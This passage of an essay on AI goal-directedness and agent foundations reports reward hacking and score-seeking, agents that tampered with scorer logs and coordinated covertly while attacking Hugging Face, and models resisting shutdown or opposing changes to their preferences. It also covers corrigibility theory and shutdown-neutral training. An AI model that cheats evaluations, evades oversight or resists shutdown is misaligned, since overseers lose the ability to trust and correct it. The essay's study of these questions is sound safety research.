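| As success | 7 of 10 | 70 per cent | Over 20 hours |

None of these is clearly the right answer. A model might cheat on a task because it can't do it properly, or even though it can.

METR's finding is some evidence of score-seeking in one of the most capable models of its time, rather than in a small laboratory model. But the finding depends on how METR defined and detected cheating, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Cheating on a coding task also shows only that a model will break rules to complete that task, and the model may have no goals that last beyond the task.

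### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board they weren't supposed to have.

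In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

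This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can pursue something persistently. In Soares's behavioural sense, the agents "wanted" the scorer to accept their answers, since they kept working toward that outcome for days and found ways around many obstacles. But this goal was specific to the test they were taking. If the investigators are right about the motive, the agents would have had no reason to continue once the scorer no longer mattered.

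In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simple explanation, roughly that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is instrumental convergence within a single task. A system with no long-term goals could therefore still do a lot of damage if its task was hard enough and it had enough time.

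The agents' motive is uncertain because the investigators had to infer it largely from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The investigators also had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI controlled access to the evidence. The test instructions also called for hacking, so the incident isn't evidence of what agents would do during ordinary office work.

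About 500 of the agents didn't take part in the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. That would be surprising if every agent had the same strong, stable goal, though some may never have had the opportunity to take part.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

If capable systems tend to become coherent agents, as the older theory predicts, larger models should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of events and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B".

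The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, which gave them the probability that a model would choose one event over the other. They then looked for utilities that could explain these probabilities. They assumed that the utility of each event varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both have a spread of 1, then the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better such utilities predict the model's other choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

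Larger models were more consistent. The researchers looked for circular preferences, like those of the agent that pays to trade in a loop. A model that chose at random between each pair of three events would have circular preferences 25 per cent of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the patterns were circular. Their preferences between gambles were also closer to what expected utility would predict.

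Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed. But larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force. They moderately liked other kinds of power, though no more than smaller models did. If the models were starting to value power because it is useful for almost any goal, we might expect more capable models to like these other kinds more.

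To see how models value the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers considered this significant because it leaves considerable weight on the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of inconsistency over time. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A year later, they will want to switch to the $1,000, unlike an agent with a stable long-term plan.

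The study provides some evidence for coherence but little about the effects of outcome-based training, because it compares models of different sizes and abilities rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that larger models had increasingly similar preferences because of shared pretraining data.

Critics also objected to forcing the models to choose. Models sometimes pick whichever option comes first, and asking in both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference. They replied that indifferent people also have to pick something, and that forced choice is common in behavioural economics. That is a reasonable defence, but a 50–50 split could also be a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described, in which case no utility function would fit the model's preferences.

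Researchers could check whether a model is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences by making one option slightly better. An indifferent model should then choose that option more often, while a model with a gap might stay evenly split, even though it prefers the improved option to the original version of it.

A stricter test of consistency uses amounts of money instead of rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller's tastes to six models and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the person to find it as attractive as another. If a traveller would pay up to $300 for one flight and up to $400 for another, and both cost the same, raising the price of the second by $100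 should make the two equally attractive.

The models' answers often didn't add up in this way. Even the best-fitting utilities left large differences, especially between the two types of question, and repeating the questions didn't remove them. This shows that a model can rank things sensibly without having one stable set of values behind its answers. It doesn't show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent, because the models were judging what someone else would want.

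### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model could show very consistent preferences on a questionnaire and never act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this by offering models outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

The researchers began by repeating the questionnaire with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and got similar results. The estimated utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that hadn't been used to estimate them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in half the cases and low in the other half. A panel of three other language models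 compared the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have done better work for the ones they preferred. When working for a preferred outcome, they won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 per cent), which is indistinguishable from chance. No model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks.

The models were capable of doing better work, and the panel was capable of noticing.

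| What the researchers changed | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Offered a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2 per cent |
| Urged the model to make an effort | 76.8 per cent |
| Called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2 per cent |
| Offered a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5 per cent |

The promised consequences did sometimes matter, since the models produced worse work when success would fund something harmful. This may be a milder form of the refusals that developers train into them, because the researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained against. So the models seem to have responded to the type of situation, not to their own ranking of outcomes.

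This is fairly strong evidence against reading the questionnaire results as goals. But the models were doing short writing tasks, with no tools and no way to affect the outcome except by writing well, and they may have doubted that the sponsor existed. A model might still act on its preferences if it could bring about the outcome directly. Zhou and Ackerman mention another experiment from 2026 in which models' preferences predicted what they advised people about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

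Games offer another way to compare stated preferences with behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) sets out a method for estimating models' economic preferences both from fifteen standard tests and from how the models play strategic games. The method puts both sets of estimates on a common scale and allows for careless choices, so that an occasional mistake isn't taken for a different preference.

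### How hard do models try?

A system that is strongly goal-directed should use whatever abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models do this when a user gives them a goal. They compared how well a model does a task with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result)

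A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The tasks were about stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent, so a good estimate required several. Random towers would average 15 cm. Suppose that a model could average 16.8 cm, judging from how accurately it measures single blocks, but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness would be

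(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took more measurements when its only task was to estimate a height than when the estimate was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

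Some models consistently tried harder than others. The models ranked in much the same order across the four main tasks, and in a fairly similar order in a persistence test where a tower fell and the model had to decide whether to rebuild it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but not enough to close the gap.

This counts against the idea that language models pursue every goal as hard as they can, at least for models from early 2025. But almost none of the evidence concerns reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often made up the results of their own actions, which made them hard to evaluate systematically. Outcome-based training on long tasks should reward a model for taking the extra measurements, so newer models might well score higher.

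The experiment also measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be lazy, or it may have learned in training to keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues compared this to an animal saving energy. A low score therefore shows only that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal it was given, and it may still have other goals.

### Are failures systematic or random?

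When a model does something wrong, it may be consistently heading for the wrong target, or it may just be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always makes the same mistake has an error-incoherence of 0.

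For coding, the researchers recorded a 1 for each test the model's program passed and a 0 for each test it failed. Suppose three models each make many attempts at a program that should pass two tests. Model A always passes the first test and fails the second. Model B passes each test half the time, at random. Model C passes each test 90 per cent of the time, also at random.

| Model | Average results | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
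|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Model C's average falls short of 1 by 0.1, and 0.1² is 0.01. Its result is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Models A and B fail equally often, but trying again would help only with B. Model C is much better than either, but a larger share of its error is random.

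Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all of these, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same question, errors were more random in long attempts than in short ones, although both were correct about as often.

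Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their random error (variance), so they improved faster at identifying the target than at pursuing it reliably.

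Averaging several answers made the models more consistent, as expected. With ten answers, variance falls to about a tenth while bias stays the same. But averaging isn't much use when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file. A larger reasoning budget also made the models slightly more consistent, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that an agent becomes more single-minded the longer it thinks. But in their tasks, the score matched what people wanted. The researchers acknowledged this and worried that bias would become the main source of error as models improved if developers trained them on a flawed objective. Their results are therefore compatible with the evidence of cheating, since an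 exploitable score can lead a model to make systematic errors.

The measure also fails to distinguish rare, deliberate sabotage from random error. If a model sabotages one program in a hundred, choosing an occasion when it predicts that nobody will notice, and otherwise does perfect work, its error will be small and nearly all variance, like model C's, with an error-incoherence of 0.99. Bias doesn't have to come from a goal either. A model can make the same mistake in long division every time without having the goal of getting the wrong answer.

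### Long-term goals, score-seeking or neither?

None of these studies shows that a reasoning model has a stable long-term goal. The best candidate is the finding that larger models prefer to keep their current preferences. But this comes from questionnaires, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment didn't work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly on a similar questionnaire. However, most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they wouldn't have detected a goal that affected a model's behaviour only over months.

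Score-seeking within a task has much better support. Models cheat more after reinforcement learning, one leading model cheated too much for METR to measure it, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get a scorer to accept their answers. But score-seeking doesn't explain everything, since models often obey when told not to cheat, some cheat just as much without reasoning, and many make random errors or skip a second measurement. Current models probably seek scores in some situations and rely on habits in others.

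To separate these explanations, researchers could take tasks on which a model already cheats and change one thing at a time.

| Change | If the model has a lasting goal | If it wants a high score on this task | If it cheats out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince it that nobody will score the work | Cheats only if that still serves its goal | Stops cheating | Keeps cheating |
| Offer it resources after the task in exchange for a lower score | Accepts if they would serve its goal | Refuses | Mostly ignores the offer |
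| Give it a new task, instructions and character | Pursues the same goal | Pursues the new score | Depends on which habits the new situation triggers |

Offering resources is the most informative change, because in most other tests a model with a lasting goal would also try to score highly. The resources could be harmless and simulated, such as computing time that a later copy of the model could use. Researchers would need to repeat the offer across many unrelated tasks, since a model might accept once only because the prompt made accepting sound polite.

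Researchers should also run the tests on versions of the same model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of rewards from that of greater ability, they could train another copy of the starting model to imitate equally successful attempts that involved no cheating, until it did the tasks about as well as the rewarded copy. If only the rewarded copy gave up points for later resources, outcome-based training would be the likely cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of real incidents to examine similar questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

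Only the developers can run most of these tests on leading models, because nobody else has the saved versions or the training data. The tests could also fail if a model realised what they were for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goal may seem helpful because behaving well is useful to it. Such a system might turn down the resources because it suspected a test. Accepting them across many tasks would therefore be good evidence of a lasting goal, but refusing them would be much weaker evidence against one, unless researchers could also identify the model's goals from its internal workings.

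## What has method-independent theory produced, and does it apply to trained systems?

In 2014, researchers who worried about goal-directed AI had little to experiment on except game-playing programs. Today they can give a reasoning model a task and a chance to cheat, and watch what it does. If AI systems are becoming more goal-directed, that is a reason to study them directly, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which claims that abstract theory will make them safer.

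One way to test premise 3 is to look at what the theory has produced so far. A theorem applies to a trained network only if the network meets the theorem's assumptions, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

### Logical induction

Probability theory usually assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but no real reasoner does. For example, some digits of π are so far along that nobody will ever calculate them. It seems reasonable to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of 10 per cent, even though the definition of π determines which value is correct.

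In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard called logical induction for probabilities like these. They treated each probability as a price in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a share in "this digit is a 7" costs $0.60 and a share in "this digit is not a 7" costs $0.30. A trader can buy both for $0.90 and be sure of getting $1. A trader can also profit by selling shares in "this digit is a 7" if their price stays at $0.30 over a long series of digits but only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

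Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Over time, its probabilities become consistent with one another, and it can become confident of a theorem well before anybody proves it. But the program is much too slow to use, and most of the guarantees have no limit on how long they take to hold.

No developer trains a network this way. The nearest thing to a test involves a related ideal called Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every possible computer program and favouring the shorter ones. A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at this kind of prediction without special training, and reported that they apparently are, though the commenter called the evidence very loose. Even if it holds up, this evidence is only about how a model forms beliefs, not what the model will do with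 them.

### Theorems about power-seeking

Turner now regrets the time he spent on theorems about power-seeking, but they are still the best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence. They describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A reward *t* steps in the future counts for γᵗ as much as one now, where γ is slightly less than 1. The power of a state *s* is

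POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Power is therefore how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a door and settle in state A or state B. We don't know its rewards, so we consider every way of assigning rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes.

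| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Settle in A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Settle in B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Settle in A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Settle in B |

Shutdown has a power of 2, its average reward. Going through the door has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can then pick the better of A and B. The agent avoids shutdown in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If one choice leads to a copy of everything that another leads to, and possibly more, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the first choice as favour the second.

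David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not shuffled versions of them. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbing her the better choice. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers favour a crime, but that doesn't make you more likely to commit one. The shuffled rewards would matter only if your upbringing, or an AI's training, could easily have produced them.

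Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent stays forever, doing things like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner's theorem most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour well, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But an intelligent agent might realise that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do.

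Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, so seeking it also need not be harmful. An agent that wants to save whales or help people would benefit from having more of it. Thorstad points out that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, someone has to argue that nothing else it cares about would hold it back. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who design the AI, so they may show only that designers should use some judgement.

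In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to connect the theory to training. They assumed that training settles an agent's rewards only for the states it visited, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits. The agent then enters a new state, from which it can shut down or reach *n* unfamiliar states that it can keep returning to. If it cares enough about the future, it will avoid shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training, or 90 per cent of them when *n* is nine.

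Krakovna and Kramár's theorem depends on all the goals being equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of someone who finds an unattended albino snake. They have never been in this situation, but they will probably leave the snake alone because they have learned about stealing in general. Trained networks also learn general concepts, so the goals are not equally likely. Belrose and Pope found the same mistaken assumption in the counting argument for scheming. Krakovna and Kramár are right that behaviour in unfamiliar states is what matters, but their theorem assumes how likely each goal is, and researchers would have to find that out by studying how networks learn.

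### Competent agents and world-models

It seems that anything that succeeds in a wide range of worlds must build a model of the world it is in. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that he would like to prove this. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt came close in 2024 by proving that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps doing nearly as well as possible when those surroundings change in many different ways.

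*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, replaces the changing surroundings with a wide range of goals. It assumes that for every goal up to a certain level of complexity,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent is at least 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The theorem shows that anyone can then work out roughly how the environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices.

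Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light 70 per cent of the time. We tell the agent that it will pull the lever ten times and must first choose between two goals. It can aim for the light to come on at most *k* times, or more than *k* times.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | What a near-perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
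| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The agent's choice changes between 6 and 7, so its behaviour shows that the light comes on about seven times in ten. A less competent agent, with a δ of 0.5, could choose either goal when *k* is 6 or 7, because the worse goal is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its behaviour would show only that the change comes somewhere between 5 and 8.

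The original proof assumed that the agent doesn't act randomly and can observe everything relevant about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that less general agents must have world-models.

Of all these results, this one comes closest to describing trained networks. It doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to have consistent preferences, and researchers can measure competence. It also gives developers a reason to doubt that they could build a very general agent that doesn't understand its surroundings. But no current model is known to be as competent, across as wide a range of goals, as the theorem assumes, and the theorem doesn't cover what an agent would pursue without being given a goal.

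According to *General agents contain world models*, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible doesn't act randomly. The theorem's name can mislead people who remember nothing else about it, and people often cite it as proof of a much broader claim, that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system.

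### Can an agent accept being shut down?

In 2015 Soares and colleagues expanded the shutdown problem into a broader one they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as the shutdown button if they break, and it makes sure its programmers can still correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues tried several designs, but none met all of these requirements.

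Their most promising design was utility indifference. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + θ if somebody does, where

θ = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, θ is 6. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause the press.

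The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent will leave it broken. If the agent builds a helper robot, it has no reason to make the robot shut down when the button is pressed. The design also assumes that programmers can write the agent's utility function, which nobody knows how to do for a trained network.

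Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who studied agents with gaps in their preferences, tried in 2024 to show exactly where the difficulty comes from. He considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley made six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
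- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what happens as a result.

The agent will therefore reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

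Thorstad thinks the theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want could reject the sixth assumption in the same way. A request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent normally expects 10 from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, but takes a request to mean there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Carrying on is now worth only

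0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

so the agent prefers to shut down. This works only if the agent agrees that the outcome would be a catastrophe. Whether trained systems share enough of our values for that is an empirical question, which Thornley's theorem can't answer.

Researchers have started to collect evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Schlatter's team said this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading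 models stopped resisting completely if the instructions also explained how to shut down.

Developers can learn from these experiments which instructions work today, and running them did not require a theorem. The results are weaker evidence about a system that has much more to gain from avoiding shutdown.

### From a theorem to a training method

Thornley's theorem applies only to agents that prefer the button to be pressed or prefer it not to be. An agent would have no reason to interfere with the button if it had no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, and still had none when one option became slightly more attractive. Thornley had earlier argued that such preferential gaps are possible.

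Thornley calls the property he wants POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is everything the agent does and observes until it shuts down. A POST agent that expects to run for an hour would rather earn $20 than $10 in that time, but it has no preference between earning $10 in one hour and $20 in two. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proved that POST and some other conditions together imply a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of running for different lengths of time, so it won't give anything up to change them.

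Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned the idea into a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small mazes. In a typical maze, the agent can press a button to delay its own shutdown, which gives it time to collect more. It goes through the same maze several times without remembering its earlier attempts. In simplified form, its reward for each attempt is

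λⁿ × (coins collected / most coins possible in an attempt of that length)

Here *n* is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, and λ is slightly less than 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent makes four attempts, collecting all the coins it can each time. If it always delays shutdown, its total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. If it chooses the length at random, with equal odds, its total averages about 3.71. Training therefore favours agents that choose randomly between shorter and longer attempts but try hard to collect coins in both.

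The researchers used two measures of success. Neutrality is how random the choice of length is, in bits:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that delays shutdown half the time scores 1 for neutrality, and one that delays it 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of available coins the agent collects at each length, weighted by how often it chooses that length. The agents in these mazes learned to be both neutral and useful.

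In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger systems. On new mazes, agents trained this way scored higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents, by 11 per cent with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and by 18 per cent with A2C. The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when they shut down.

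| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row makes the method look better than it is. A model that pays to influence its shutdown 30 per cent of the time on every prompt would score 0 there, because paying is never its most likely choice. A fully neutral agent would never pay, but after training, Qwen still paid with an average probability of 0.30 and Llama with 0.23. This is a large improvement in a setting the training didn't cover, but it falls well short of the theorem's result for an ideal agent.

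Thorstad objects that the method has a high "safety tax", meaning that it makes AI less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down, or two if it presses the delay button. A conventional agent presses the button and gets two. A neutral agent chooses at random and averages 1.5. If the delay makes 100 coins available, the conventional agent gets all 100 and the neutral one averages 50.5. Both agents still have a usefulness score of 1, since each collects everything it can in the time it has. The score leaves out the loss Thorstad describes, so the gains of 11 and 18 per cent don't answer his objection. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

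How much the tax matters depends on the job. An AI that answers questions rarely needs to decide how long it will run, so it might lose almost nothing. A robot that has to recharge its own battery to finish a month's work could lose a lot, unless its owners arrange the charging.

This is the best case so far of method-independent theory leading to something developers could use. The theory provided a property to aim for, a reward that encourages it, and a reason to expect the property to prevent resistance in new situations. But that reason applies only if a trained model also meets the theorem's other conditions, and it's unclear whether the theory was needed. Researchers could train one copy of a model with this method and another simply to obey shutdown requests, then compare the two on long tasks where staying on is very valuable. If the first copy resisted shutdown less, that would be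 good evidence for premise 3.

### Does the theory assume too little?

Some critics of agent foundations think its researchers are attempting an impossible task. Anyone who studies future AI has to make assumptions about it. Making more assumptions lets researchers prove or test more, but also makes them more likely to be wrong. One critic argued in 2023 that researchers who experiment on current language models may assume too much, while those in agent foundations assume so little that they can hardly make progress. They may assume only that future systems will be agents of some kind.

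The critic preferred to assume that future AI will consist of neural networks, and to look for general principles about how networks learn. Researchers can observe such principles in today's networks, and the principles might still hold for much more powerful ones. For example, some evidence suggests that networks learn a series of separate skills, starting with the most useful. If that's right, a network is unlikely to acquire some simple core of intelligence suddenly, late in training, because it would have learned anything so useful much earlier. That would be some reason to doubt that a sudden jump in ability will make safety methods stop working.

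The critic added that one important problem, a network learning a different goal from the one it is trained on, comes from how developers build AI. A theory of agents in general is little help in explaining how gradient descent leads to one goal rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

A defender replied that human values have to survive more than one change. If developers align a neural network and it then designs a more powerful successor that isn't a neural network, principles about how networks learn wouldn't apply to the successor. This is a good reply for anyone planning for the very long term, but the aligned network might be better than people at working out the theory for its successor.

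The results so far partly support the critic. Turner's theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's goals, and very little follows from them about what a trained system will do. The theorem about world-models doesn't mention neural networks either, but it has a substantial conclusion because it makes one strong assumption, competence across many goals, that researchers can check. Whether researchers can check a theorem's assumptions seems to matter more than how many it makes.

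### Does agent foundations need experiments?

Altair defends his lack of experiments by comparing agent foundations to the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had found the right definition of computation, mathematicians could learn much about it without checking their results against real machines. In *Agent foundations*, Altair suggests that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out much of the theory a century early if they had thought the world depended on it. He doesn't think Archimedes could have, because people need some experience to find the right concepts, but he thinks researchers today have plenty of experience of agents.

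On this view, AI researchers already have the information they need. They know how learning algorithms work but still have to determine what those algorithms will produce, much as a mathematician knows the axioms but not yet which conjectures follow from them.

In the longest reply to Altair's essay, a commenter argues that computation may be an exception, because few of the familiar ideas people have tried to define exactly turned out to have a neat definition. The commenter adds that the elegant mathematics we remember is the small share that proved useful. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that Einstein, Galileo and Claude Shannon's information theory all owed a great deal to thinking from first principles. The first commenter replied that scientists kept those ideas because they passed later tests.

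Altair's position is less extreme than it first seemed. He said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, he didn't yet have such a theory. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he had hoped for a substantial body of results within six years, even if negative. A commenter there wondered how anyone would know in the meantime whether he was making real progress.

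A reply to *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* offers a different defence, arguing that theory is all we have because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and doing so afterwards may be too dangerous. This is true of superintelligence itself, but experiments on weaker systems can still be useful. A theory that correctly predicted how today's agents respond to shutdown, and how that changes as they become more capable, would be easier to trust than an untested one.

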